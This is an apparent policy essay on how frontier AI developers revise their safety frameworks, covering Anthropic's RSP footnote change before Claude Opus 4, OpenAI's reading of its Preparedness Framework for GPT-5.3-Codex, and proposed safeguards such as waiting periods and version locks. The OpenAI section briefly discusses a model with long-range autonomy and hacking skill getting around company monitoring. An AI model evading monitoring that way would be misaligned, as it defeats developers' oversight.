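One Roadmap goal covered how long Anthropic keeps customer data, which affects its ability to detect misuse. The company promised an internal report by April 1 and planned to set new Roadmap goals based on it, or announce within six weeks that it wouldn't. It finished the report on March 29. On May 5 it announced that it would set no new goal, saying that a major project on data retention was under way and that "other internal processes" would keep the work moving. Anthropic had reserved the right to do this, and it accurately listed the goal as completed. But the follow-up work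 moved from a public list with deadlines to internal processes that outsiders can't see.

Another goal was about Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave. In February the company aimed to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days would run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic had revised the text internally on March 1 and deployed the first model trained on it on August 1, the deadline would have been May 30 under the February wording and October 30 under the July wording.

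Anthropic retired the whole goal on October 19, eighteen days after its target date. It had kept the Constitution public and up to date, but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the Constitution. It did so, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. That is a sensible reason to drop a check, although this one may have found nothing new because it was weak. Anthropic kept only the 90-day promise and said it would publish more about its thinking on alignment goals.

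A third goal included building a small-scale mock-up of a highly secure research environment, with matching physical security controls. Anthropic reported in October that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" but had not focused on the physical controls. The archive lists the goal as completed. On the same day, Anthropic added physical security at its data centres to another goal, due in July 2027. An independent grader might have marked the mock-up goal as partly met.

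The Roadmap and the policy also no longer match. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic says it will carry out systematic alignment assessments once a model crosses the automated research threshold. According to a footnote, the column containing this item only summarises commitments made in other sections and documents. Anthropic has retired the corresponding Roadmap goal, so a reader could argue either that the sentence in the policy still binds the company or that it summarises a goal that no longer exists. The ambiguity matters little for now because Anthropic still carries out such assessments.

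Anthropic rewrote the novel weapons threshold in the policy in May, but the Roadmap still had the February wording in October. Both documents attach the same extra protections to the threshold. If a model met one definition but not the other, it would be unclear whether Anthropic had promised those protections. This looks more like neglect than a tactic, but it lets the company choose which text to rely on.

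### How nuclear plants relocate requirements

The technical specifications are the part of a US nuclear plant's licence that sets operating limits, lists equipment that must be working and specifies how often the operator must test it. An operator needs a licence amendment to change any of them. Over the years they accumulated details that had little to do with safety, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed criteria for what had to stay. It issued these as a policy statement in 1993 and added them to its regulations, at 10 CFR 50.36, in 1995.

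A requirement to keep something working or within limits must stay in the technical specifications if it concerns any of the following:

1. instruments that warn the control room of significant deterioration in the boundary holding the reactor's coolant
2. a condition that the plant's accident analysis takes as its starting point
3. equipment that the accident analysis relies on to bring an accident under control
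4. equipment that operating experience or a risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety

Operators could move requirements that met none of the criteria into documents they control, such as a technical requirements manual. They can usually change such a manual under 10 CFR 50.59, so changes to the moved requirements no longer automatically need approval, but operators still have to screen each change and keep records for inspectors.

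Moving details out of a plant's licence changes the licence, so the NRC has to approve it. When plants converted to the newer format, NRC reviewers listed the details being removed, the document each would move to, and the procedure that would govern later changes, so their review covered where the details went as well as their removal.

In 1988, the NRC's Generic Letter 88-16 let operators move limits that change whenever a plant refuels out of the technical specifications and into a separate report. In return, the specifications had to name the NRC-approved methods for calculating those limits, and the operator had to send the NRC each new report. The operator could then update a limit without an amendment, but couldn't switch to a more convenient way of calculating it.

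Both ideas would suit safety frameworks. An AI developer's closest equivalent to an accident analysis is the argument in its Risk Report that the danger is acceptable. Any safeguard this argument relies on would have to stay in the framework, while the model of security key that staff carry could go elsewhere. A developer could also move its numerical pass marks for tests into an annex if the framework specified how to derive them.

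The developer could game the test because it also writes the Risk Report. It could revise the report's argument to no longer rely on a safeguard, then move that safeguard out of the public framework. To prevent this, reviewers would have to use the argument that was in force when the anchor version passed full review.

### Following one promise

Suppose a framework contains this commitment: "Two authorised employees must approve any copying of model weights, and an outside firm will test this control every six months." The developer replaces it with "We protect model weights as described in our Security Standard." The Security Standard is a public web page that the head of security may edit, and it contains the old sentence under the heading "Current practices". Four months later, the head of security edits the page, changing two employees to one and six months to twelve.

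The move passes the simple test because the safeguard and the testing interval stay the same and outsiders can still read about them. The test does not cover the edit that takes the commitment out of the public framework.

One remedy is a rule that a commitment's new document must keep all four properties. The Security Standard keeps one, because outsiders can read it. It lacks the other three, because it describes current practices instead of making a promise, the head of security can change what previously needed the board's approval, and the web page has no changelog. The move therefore goes to full review. The developer could avoid this, and make the move harmless, by stating in the framework that the Security Standard is binding, requiring board approval for changes to it, and publishing a changelog. But the rule applies only when a commitment moves, so the reviewers would also have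 to screen later edits to the new document.

A commitment register would help them do that. It is a numbered public list of every commitment, recording where each one now stands and how binding it is. The entry for this promise might develop as follows:

| | Before the move | After the move | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Two approvers, test every six months | Two approvers, test every six months | One approver, test every twelve months |
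| Location | Framework | Security Standard | Security Standard |
| Force | Promise | Description of practice | Description of practice |
| Who may change it | Board | Head of security | Head of security |
| Last full review | Version 1 | Version 1 | Version 1 |

If a developer kept a register of its promises, each change to an entry would go through the screening test, whichever document it came from. Entries would keep their numbers permanently, and a retired promise would stay on the list with the reason for retiring it, much as Anthropic already archives its Roadmap goals. A register would have been especially useful for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which had no redline, because Anthropic would have had to account for every old entry.

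A developer that keeps its own register can fail to record an edit, so someone else has to compare the register with the documents periodically. Someone also has to decide what counts as a commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The study found that vague commitments made the frameworks less useful for holding companies to account. If a company promises "appropriate" security, for example, its entry in the register would hardly ever need to change.

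Incorporation by reference keeps later edits from changing a commitment. The framework would state that the Security Standard "dated March 1" forms part of it. If the head of security later edits the web page, the commitment stays as it was on March 1. If staff then let one person approve a copy, the company has broken its framework, unless the board has adopted a newer edition and the revision has gone through the screening test. Similarly, when US federal agencies incorporate an outside standard into a regulation, the regulation covers only the edition they approved.

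The date is essential because if the framework incorporated the Security Standard "as amended from time to time", the head of security could rewrite part of the framework alone. But with a fixed date, even harmless edits to the standard require a new revision of the framework. The developer could collect these edits and adopt a new edition every few months, but would have to follow the old text until then.

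These designs are harder to apply if the Security Standard is private. The developer could then deposit a dated copy of every version with an auditor, who would compare them and publish a short finding, such as "the approval control is weaker than in March". The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of each version, which is a short code calculated from the text. The code changes if a single character does. Outsiders couldn't reconstruct the document from the hash, but if the document later became public, they could check that it was the version the auditor had seen. A hash doesn't show whether a revision corrected a comma or removed a safeguard, so it can't replace the auditor's reading.

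### Details that should stay secret

A developer has good reasons to hide some of its security arrangements. A thief would benefit from knowing which systems the company doesn't monitor, or which copies of the weights are fake. But Anthropic's 2024 list shows how much a company can disclose safely. In it, Anthropic said publicly that it planned to use fake weights, without saying where it would put them.

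The invented commitment can be split in the same way. Publishing the testing interval and the rule that two people must approve each copy would give attackers little help. The names of the approvers and the software they use could go into a private annex. A developer that moved the whole commitment there would have to explain why the number of approvers was sensitive.

For the private part, the test could check whether an independent reviewer can read the commitment and publish an opinion, rather than whether outsiders can read it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy already has a procedure like this for Risk Reports. In a full external review, reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They then say publicly whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance and whether any redacted passage is material to their disagreements with the report. A similar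 procedure could cover internal security standards.

Employees can also act as a check. Anthropic relies on them to object if a public report leaves out too much, and its policy notes that many will see the unredacted version. Since version 3.4, the policy has guaranteed full access to only 200 employees, on the grounds that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company. The concern is reasonable, but the policy doesn't specify how Anthropic will choose the 200. Its requirement to disclose redactions also applies only to the public version, so other employees may not know what is missing from theirs.

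A fixed minimum also becomes weaker as the company grows. Two hundred people are 10% of a staff of 2,000 but only 4% of a staff of 5,000. Anthropic could set the minimum as a percentage, but then more people would have access to the information it most wants to protect. It could instead keep the number at 200 and reserve some of the places for randomly chosen staff outside management.

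## How can the timing of a revision defeat the test?

A developer can defeat the simple test by releasing its model before reviewers have finished examining the policy change. This works even when the reviewer answers yes and the test sends the weakening to full review, whereas splitting, relabeling or moving a change is meant to make the reviewer answer no.

A developer can revise its framework just before a release, so that the new model only has to meet the lower standard. It can publish the revision when few people are paying attention. It can also release the model before a review or a safety report is due, so that outsiders' objections come too late to affect the decision.

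### An April release

Suppose a framework requires 600 hours of outside red-teaming before the developer releases any model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The developer plans to release such a model on April 2.

| Date | What the developer does | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Finds that the model needs the red-teaming | Nothing, as there is no revision |
| March 25 | Sees that testers will finish only 350 hours in time | Nothing |
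| April 1 | Cuts the requirement to 300 hours, effective at once | The reviewer flags the change and full review begins |
| April 2 | Releases the model | The review is one day old |
| April 22 | Sells access to the model | The reviewers find the cut unjustified |
| May 2 | Publishes its safety report | Outsiders learn that testers did 350 hours |

Only the screening happens before the release, and it doesn't stop a revision from taking effect. The full review comes 20 days after the release, and the safety report 30 days after. By then the reviewers can only ask the developer to finish the testing or to withdraw a model that customers already use. If the developer has let people download the weights, it can't withdraw the model.

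The developer may believe, perhaps correctly, that 350 hours were enough, but it reached that view a week before a deadline it was going to miss.

When safeguards aren't ready for a planned release, a developer can delay the release instead of rewriting the requirement, though a delay costs much more than a rewrite. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the pause Anthropic announced in November 2026 would last six weeks, or longer if its chief executive was not satisfied with progress by January.

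A developer may not need to revise anything if its framework lets it run checks late. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let the company test models for dangerous hacking abilities either before or after deployment. Developers can also publish safety reports late. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), noted that Google DeepMind had taken weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model that year, and that the first version had few details.

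### Eight days in May 2025

The clearest documented case of a weakening just before a release involves one footnote. At the time, Anthropic's policy required protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The security half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The main text listed employees among the potential thieves, along with criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, and the footnote specified which employees were excluded.

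In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, narrowed this promise to "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people without access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has lasting access to those systems or "can request time-limited access".

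| Insider | Version 2.1, read strictly | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access and can't request it | Covered | Covered |
| Can request temporary access | Covered | Excluded |
| Has lasting access | Covered | Excluded |
| Works for a foreign state, but isn't highly sophisticated | Covered | Excluded |
| Works for a foreign state and is highly sophisticated | Excluded | Excluded |

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. An employee with no skill at theft counted as a sophisticated insider if they could request an hour of access to the right system. The footnote also didn't specify whether staff at the cloud companies that host the weights counted as insiders.

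Anthropic argued in the changelog that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards across many requests) than through theft. It said the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change that risk much. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do an entry-level researcher's job, but for those models the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI system itself. On its website, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision".

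Eight days later, on May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was the first model to get ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) confirms the date. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with it, stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights. The company also said it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats", which it had just excluded.

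The simple test would have flagged the footnote because the footnote reduced a required safeguard. Full review would then have begun on May 14 at the earliest and would have had eight days to finish. Anthropic's amendment clause set no minimum notice for a new version.

### Did the change hide a breach?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected on May 23 in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a thread he had started the year before. He doubted the change was minor. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could access "systems that process model weights", and he guessed it might be a large share of the technical staff. If so, he doubted the company could be highly protected against organised criminals, whom the standard still covered, because hackers typically break in by taking over an insider's account. Employees would also find it harder to judge the company's security,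 since they could no longer ask themselves how easily they could steal the weights.

Greenblatt also rejected much of Anthropic's reasoning. As models became more valuable, someone might steal one for commercial reasons, and the weights could then spread widely. A stolen model that could do an entry-level researcher's job might help a less careful company speed up its own AI research.

Greenblatt then argued that the timing suggested an earlier breach. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. He suspected that the protections Anthropic had ready at that point met the new standard but not the old one, "otherwise why did they change the bar?" In that case, the company might have been breaking its policy until May 14.

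Greenblatt also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or by deleting every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed. A late security assessment, beyond what the standard required, might have found a weakness that the company temporarily fixed. It was also technically possible that Anthropic had decided the model needed ASL-3 only after changing the footnote. Greenblatt hoped not, because the decision would then have come only about a week before the release, and delaying tests until the standard had dropped would be especially bad behavior.

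Anthropic's policy makes a breach less certain than the dates suggest. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as ASL-3. The policy also may not have required ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, since Anthropic described them as precautionary and said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. If Anthropic adopted the higher standard voluntarily, falling short of it before May 14 did not breach the policy. But the policy also required the protections for any model that the company couldn't show to be safely below the threshold. If Opus 4 was such a model, the protections were mandatory even though Anthropic called them precautionary.

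To settle this, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the threshold, and would need an assessment of whether its security met the old footnote. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had started preparing for models after Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need ASL-3. That makes a last-minute scramble less likely, but it also means Anthropic had time to notice the problem with the footnote and publish the change earlier.

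Greenblatt didn't think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal in itself. He praised Anthropic for publishing and explaining its changes, and said other companies had made weaker security commitments. His main complaint was that outsiders had to take so much on trust.

### Judgement close to the decision

In the same thread, Owen Cotton-Barratt questioned whether late changes are wrong. He wrote that a company that understood the risks long in advance should not be lowering its standards at the last minute, but that companies don't yet understand these risks well and learn more as the decision approaches. A company using its best judgement could then rightly conclude that a lower standard is enough. He accepted that biased judgement would produce the same pattern and that outsiders would struggle to tell it from good judgement. He saw this as a reason to want something other than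 voluntary policies, but not to treat companies as if they were already bound by stricter rules.

Greenblatt answered that people need to see a policy in advance so that they can criticise it and push for a better one. If a company changes the text at the last minute, people may not have time to understand the change before it matters. He proposed that substantially weakening a policy just as it comes into use should be considered "somewhat bad" by default, particularly without a satisfactory explanation. Anthropic had explained why it changed the footnote but not why it did so that week. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic, and suggested that companies set rules for changing their policies, perhaps including a public comment period.

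If his defence is right and companies simply see more clearly as a release approaches, some of their late revisions should tighten the rules. Outsiders could check this over many revisions, and if nearly all the late ones loosened the rules, that would point to pressure or bias. The check is imperfect because a company can add protection without changing its policy, but has to revise the policy or break it to provide less than it requires. Even unbiased companies would therefore publish more late revisions that loosen the rules than late revisions that tighten them.

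### How often a revision lands near a release by chance

Several other revisions came out close to releases. Google DeepMind updated its framework on February 4, 2025, a day before it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro. OpenAI's April 2025 update came a day before its o3 model. xAI replaced its draft framework that August, about a week before releasing the coding model that scored badly on the lying benchmark. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy followed Claude Opus 4.6 by 19 days. But Google DeepMind's next update came 57 days before Gemini 3, and Meta published its first framework two months before Llama 4.

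These gaps mean little without a base rate, because developers release models often. If a developer makes n releases a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls within a given period of d days is 1 − e^(−nd/365).

| Releases a year | Release within 8 days after a revision | Release within 30 days after | Release within 30 days before or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 28% | 48% |
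| 6 | 12% | 39% | 63% |
| 12 | 23% | 63% | 86% |

Anthropic released new models six times in 2025. At that rate, almost two-thirds of revisions would fall within 30 days of a release even if the drafters ignored the release schedule. The share would be higher if releases were evenly spaced.

An eight-day gap is less likely, at 12% for a single revision, but anyone searching through a company's revisions has several chances to find one. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between 2023 and July 2026. With six releases a year, there is a 65% chance that at least one of eight randomly timed revisions would come eight days or less before a release.

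So the dates alone are weak evidence against Anthropic. The subject of the revision is stronger evidence, because the company loosened the same security standard it was about to apply for the first time, and the calculation doesn't cover that coincidence. The coincidence still doesn't prove a bad motive, since staff preparing to apply a standard will read it closely and find the parts that don't work.

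### Publishing when nobody is looking

Most research on whether companies hide bad news looks at earnings announcements, because share prices show how strongly investors react. Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet, in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2009), found that the immediate price response was 15% weaker on Fridays than on other weekdays, and the delayed response was 70% stronger. They concluded that the coming weekend distracted investors, who caught up later.

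Later work cast doubt on the Friday effect. In *Are Friday Announcements Special?* (2016), Roni Michaely, Amir Rubin and Alexander Vedrashko found that companies that announce on Fridays differ from other companies and get weaker reactions on other days too. Once they corrected for this, the effect disappeared.

Ed deHaan, Terry Shevlin and Jacob Thornock studied other ways of avoiding attention in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* (2015). Companies tended to report bad news after trading hours, on days when many others were reporting, and with less advance notice, and these announcements did get less attention. Companies also reported bad news on Fridays, but the researchers found no drop in attention on those days. When a company scheduled a Friday announcement, its share price tended to fall beforehand, perhaps because investors guessed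 that the news would be bad.

A safety framework has no share price and far fewer readers than an earnings report. A rule against Friday revisions would achieve little. The finding on advance notice probably applies best to safety frameworks, because a careful reader needs time to review a revision, whatever day it is published.

A company may attract the least attention if it weakens its framework well before a release. On May 22, 2025, when Opus 4 made the issue relevant, Lovely wrote about Anthropic's promise to define each safety level's tests in advance. Anthropic had dropped that promise 52 days earlier, in version 2.1. If a company revises its policy just before a release, it can expect critics to read the new version within days, as Greenblatt did, but by then the model is out. Critics have time to object to a revision made months earlier, but they may not notice the problem.

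### Waiting periods and public comment

Under a waiting period, a revision that weakens the policy takes effect only some time after the developer publishes it. With a 30-day wait, the footnote Anthropic published on May 14 would have taken effect on June 13. The company could still have released Opus 4 on May 22, but it would have had to meet the old standard until June 13.

The wait before a weaker policy takes effect has to be longer than the full review. If reviewers need three weeks and the wait is two, the weaker policy takes effect before they finish. A designer could instead delay it until the reviewers approve it, but then slow or hostile reviewers could block it indefinitely. A better design would give the reviewers a deadline and keep the old policy in force if they reject the change.

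A developer can get around a waiting period by publishing a weaker policy months before it needs it. Outsiders then have more time to respond, which is the purpose of the rule, but they don't know which model will benefit. The rule could require the developer to name any model it already expects to release under the new text. Some developers would object that this reveals their plans to competitors, so they could name the models privately to the reviewers.

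A public comment period lets outsiders respond to a revision during the wait. The developer publishes a draft with its reasons, then answers the main objections before adopting the final text. It can still defeat the purpose by ignoring the comments or publishing a long draft just before a holiday. Good criticism is also scarce. Greenblatt said that posts like his were so time-consuming and costly that he had kept some other concerns about AI companies to himself. A developer that wants useful comments could pay several independent reviewers to write them.

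US federal agencies already follow a similar rule. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires them to publish a new regulation at least 30 days before it takes effect, with exceptions for regulations that relieve a restriction, interpretations of existing rules, and cases where an agency has good cause. The wait is largely meant to give the people who must obey a new rule time to prepare. An AI safety framework protects the public from the company that wrote it, so it would need to do the opposite, delaying looser rules and applying stricter ones at once. It should also leave out the exception for interpretations, which a developer could use for any change it called a clarification.

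### Freezes before a release

A freeze is stricter than a waiting period because it bars a developer from publishing a weaker version of its framework during the 30 days before a release.

But the developer chooses the release date, so it can revise the framework 31 days before release. It can also argue about what counts as a release. For example, it could give a model to a few hundred trial customers on May 1, weaken the framework on May 10 and open the model to everyone on June 15. This would comply with a freeze that applies only to general availability. The freeze should therefore start before anyone outside the team that built the model first uses it.

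Frequent releases make a freeze impractical. Six evenly spaced releases a year, each with a 30-day freeze, would bar a developer from weakening its policy for 180 days. Twelve would bar it for 360 days, leaving only five to correct an unworkable commitment. A designer could apply the freeze only to clauses that affect the coming model, but then someone would have to decide which clauses those are.

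### Version locks

A version lock fixes which version of the framework applies to each model. If the lock date is the start of training, the developer must release the model under the version in force on that day, even if it has since revised the framework. Weakening the framework can then help only models that the developer has not yet started to train, so the developer has no reason to hurry a weaker version through just before a release.

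Anthropic trained Opus 4 partly on public information from as late as March 2025, according to its system card, which describes the model and its tests. Training had therefore almost certainly begun before May 14, so a lock would have kept the old footnote in force for that model.

The test's weak point is how it defines the start of training. Developers build new models on top of old ones, train them in stages and restart runs that go wrong. After weakening its framework, a developer could restart the final stage and call the result a new model. If the framework became stricter, it could instead treat a much-changed model as a continuation of one it began years earlier. Registering each training run with an auditor on the day it starts would make both moves harder, as would counting any model built on an existing one as part of the earlier run.

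A version lock can also do harm by keeping outdated protections in place. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, discovers in March that models like the one it is training can help with a new kind of attack, and adds a safeguard to its framework in April. Under a simple lock, the January model would not need that safeguard. The developer should instead have to meet the stricter version of each clause, whether it comes from the locked text or the current one.

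Locking each model to one version of the framework makes more work for the developer's staff. If revisions come every five weeks and a model takes six months to get from training to release, the framework will change about five times in that period, and several models in development may be locked to different versions. A locked version may also contain a requirement that turns out to be impossible to meet, such as a test that no longer gives meaningful results. The developer then needs a way to ask full reviewers for an exemption, or it will have to choose between cancelling the model and breaking its policy.

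### Delaying only the weakenings

A rule that delays every revision would be simple, but it could hold up an urgent improvement. If a developer discovers a new jailbreak and wants its framework to require a stronger classifier, it shouldn't have to wait a month. It can install the classifier immediately, but until the revision takes effect, nothing in the framework prevents the developer from removing it.

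If only weakenings have to wait, the waiting period delays only the ones that the screening test identifies. If the test catches 80% of weakenings, the other 20% take effect at once. A waiting period for all revisions would delay every weakening, however inaccurate the test was.

Version 2.2 shows how such a mistake could happen. The old footnote mentioned "most insider risk" without explaining it, while the new one defined two kinds of insider. A hurried reviewer might have welcomed the extra precision and accepted Anthropic's description of the revision as minor. Under a one-way rule, that reviewer would have let the change take effect the same day, so doubtful cases should wait.

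A developer could also combine a change that weakens the policy with an urgent one that strengthens it, and tell reviewers that it needs both immediately. Reviewers can usually separate the two. For example, a new classifier requirement could apply on Monday while a cut in testing hours waits for review. If the changes can't be separated, the developer can follow whichever text, old or new, is stricter on each point until the review ends.

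Occasionally a developer needs to weaken its framework urgently. For example, it might discover that hackers can break into a logging system that the framework requires, and need to switch the system off at once. An emergency exception could allow this, provided the developer publishes its reason the same day and the exception expires after, say, 14 days. To stop a developer from chaining exceptions, only the full reviewers should be able to renew one. They should also decide whether the developer may release a new model while the exception is in force.

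## How does a vague starting text protect later weakening?

Anchor versions, waiting periods and version locks all rely on an older text that ruled something out. If that text ruled out almost nothing, a reviewer will find almost no weakening in later versions.

### Weakening without revising

Suppose two developers each arrange 600 hours of outside red-teaming before releasing a model. One has promised "at least 600 hours" and the other "an appropriate amount". Over the next few years, both want to do less.

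| Hours of red-teaming | Promise of "at least 600 hours" | Promise of "an appropriate amount" |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
| 300 | Needs a revision, which goes to full review | Keeps the promise |
| 40 | Needs a revision, which goes to full review | Arguably keeps the promise |

The second developer never has to revise its framework, so nobody runs the screening test. If it does change the wording, for example to "a proportionate amount", the reviewer compares two phrases that permit the same conduct and correctly answers no to all four questions of the simple test. An anchor version only gives the reviewer an earlier vague text to compare against, and a version lock only holds the next model to that text.

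This works only if the wording is vague from the start. If a developer replaces "at least 600 hours" with "an appropriate amount", it has weakened its promise, because it may now stop at 300 hours, and a reviewer who asks what each text permits will notice. But a screening test introduced today would start from existing frameworks, including any vague wording in them.

### When vagueness pays

A developer that knows about the screening test can plan for it by choosing whether to make its original promise precise or vague. A precise promise earns more trust from employees, customers and legislators, and B is the value of that extra trust. With probability p, the promise later turns out to be inconvenient. A developer that wrote precisely must then go through a full review, where C is the harm from delay and embarrassment, while one that wrote vaguely can change what it does without that review.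 The developer is better off writing precisely if B is greater than p × C, or equivalently if p is less than B/C.

A test could also make vague wording costly, for instance by sending vague clauses to full review. If that costs the developer V, precision pays as long as p is below (B + V)/C. The figures here are invented, with B set at 10:

| Arrangement | C | V | Precision pays if the chance of loosening is below |
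|---|---|---|---|
| No screening test, only public criticism | 12 | 0 | 83% |
| The simple test | 40 | 0 | 25% |
| A test that also sends vague clauses to review | 40 | 15 | 63% |
| The same, with a quicker review for honest corrections | 20 | 15 | Always |

A developer that thinks there is a 50% chance it will have to loosen its promise would write the promise precisely if there were no test, but vaguely under the simple test. Introducing the test would then encourage the wording that defeats it.

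Developers are most likely to have to loosen a promise when it covers something they know little about, usually capabilities that no model has yet. So they have the most reason to be vague about the most dangerous models, even if they don't plan to weaken anything.

Precision has a real benefit, though it is hard to measure. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled talking with Anthropic employees about whether the company had once promised not to push AI capabilities forward. The employees contrasted any such vague promises with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Some of the anger at version 3.0 came from people who had taken that commitment seriously.

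### What Anthropic removed in 2024

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy contained several numbers and named tests, and version 2.0 replaced many of them with general standards. One was a rule about elicitation, the extra training and prompting that testers use to draw out what a model can do. Anthropic lists the changes in its changelog, and the current text shows where they ended up:

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
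|---|---|---|---|
| Margin below a threshold | Sixfold buffer | Informal estimates of the effect of further scaling and research | No stated margin |
| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Enough to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
| Choice of tests | Specified in advance | An argument that the model is far enough from the threshold | Test results for each model covered, with the tests left open |
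| Timing | Every three months | After six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective compute | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus analyses of much more capable models |

Anthropic had a reason for each change. The three-month interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. Specific methods could become outdated as research advanced. Tests chosen in advance might miss new risks, or might give a warning well before the danger Anthropic cared about. Anthropic could not yet measure the buffer with confidence but still called it an aspirational goal.

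Besides the late tests and the missing buffer, Anthropic's 2024 compliance review found that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic concluded from these shortfalls that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance. These aims conflict to some extent. Anthropic could tell that its tests were three days late only because the policy gave a number of months. Reviewers would have much less to measure if they were checking whether it had made "significant effort".

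SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, called version 2.0 weaker and vaguer than its predecessor. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, so outsiders had to trust the company to handle things appropriately. Another critic's example of a lost condition was the old trigger for autonomous behaviour, which a model met by passing at least 50% of the specified tasks. But this critic also thought the first version had been too loose to constrain Anthropic much.

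A vaguer standard can also be stricter. If serious attackers would use 3% of a model's compute to draw out its abilities, then matching their efforts requires three times what version 1.0 did. But Anthropic itself estimates how much attackers would use. If it decided next year that they would use only 0.2%, it could reduce its own effort to match without changing the policy's text.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem in version 3.4, saying that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. For the industry as a whole, it instead recommends that developers provide strong arguments. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment is, suggests that third parties should judge the arguments, and hopes to become more specific over time. Karnofsky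 goes further, according to Zvi, and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake, preferring aspirational goals.

If reviewers had fully reviewed version 2.0 and accepted Anthropic's reasons, as they reasonably might have, the vaguer text would have become the new anchor, and later reviewers would have had little to compare further revisions with.

### OpenAI's missing condition

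A commitment can be fairly specific and still leave a gap that the developer fills later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table of dangerous capabilities, with the risks and safeguards for each. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. The table requires protections against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for any "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, and mentions no other condition.

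In the risks column, however, OpenAI says the danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model with this ability could carry out a long series of steps, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. If it also had hacking skill, it could get around the company's monitoring.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. In a note near the end, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to the note, the framework was meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

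| Model rated High in cybersecurity | Safeguards on OpenAI's reading | Safeguards on the critics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Has shown long-range autonomy | Required | Required |
| Nobody can measure its autonomy reliably | Not required | Required |
| Clearly lacks long-range autonomy | Not required | Required |

GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the middle row. OpenAI said it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that these tests did not show that the model had this autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because one of its earlier, weaker models already led benchmarks for working autonomously.

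The system card partly supports the critics. US government testers found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That falls short of carrying out an attack alone, but it suggests that whether the model had long-range autonomy was an open question. OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it.

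Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Their reading fits the text better, because the drafters put a condition about the scale of internal use in the safeguards column and could have added one about autonomy. But OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and the only misalignment risk in that row depends on autonomy.

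Whichever reading is right, a test that compares versions of the framework would have found no revision, because OpenAI explained its interpretation in a system card and left the framework unchanged. Outsiders learned of the narrower reading too late to object before the model came out. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

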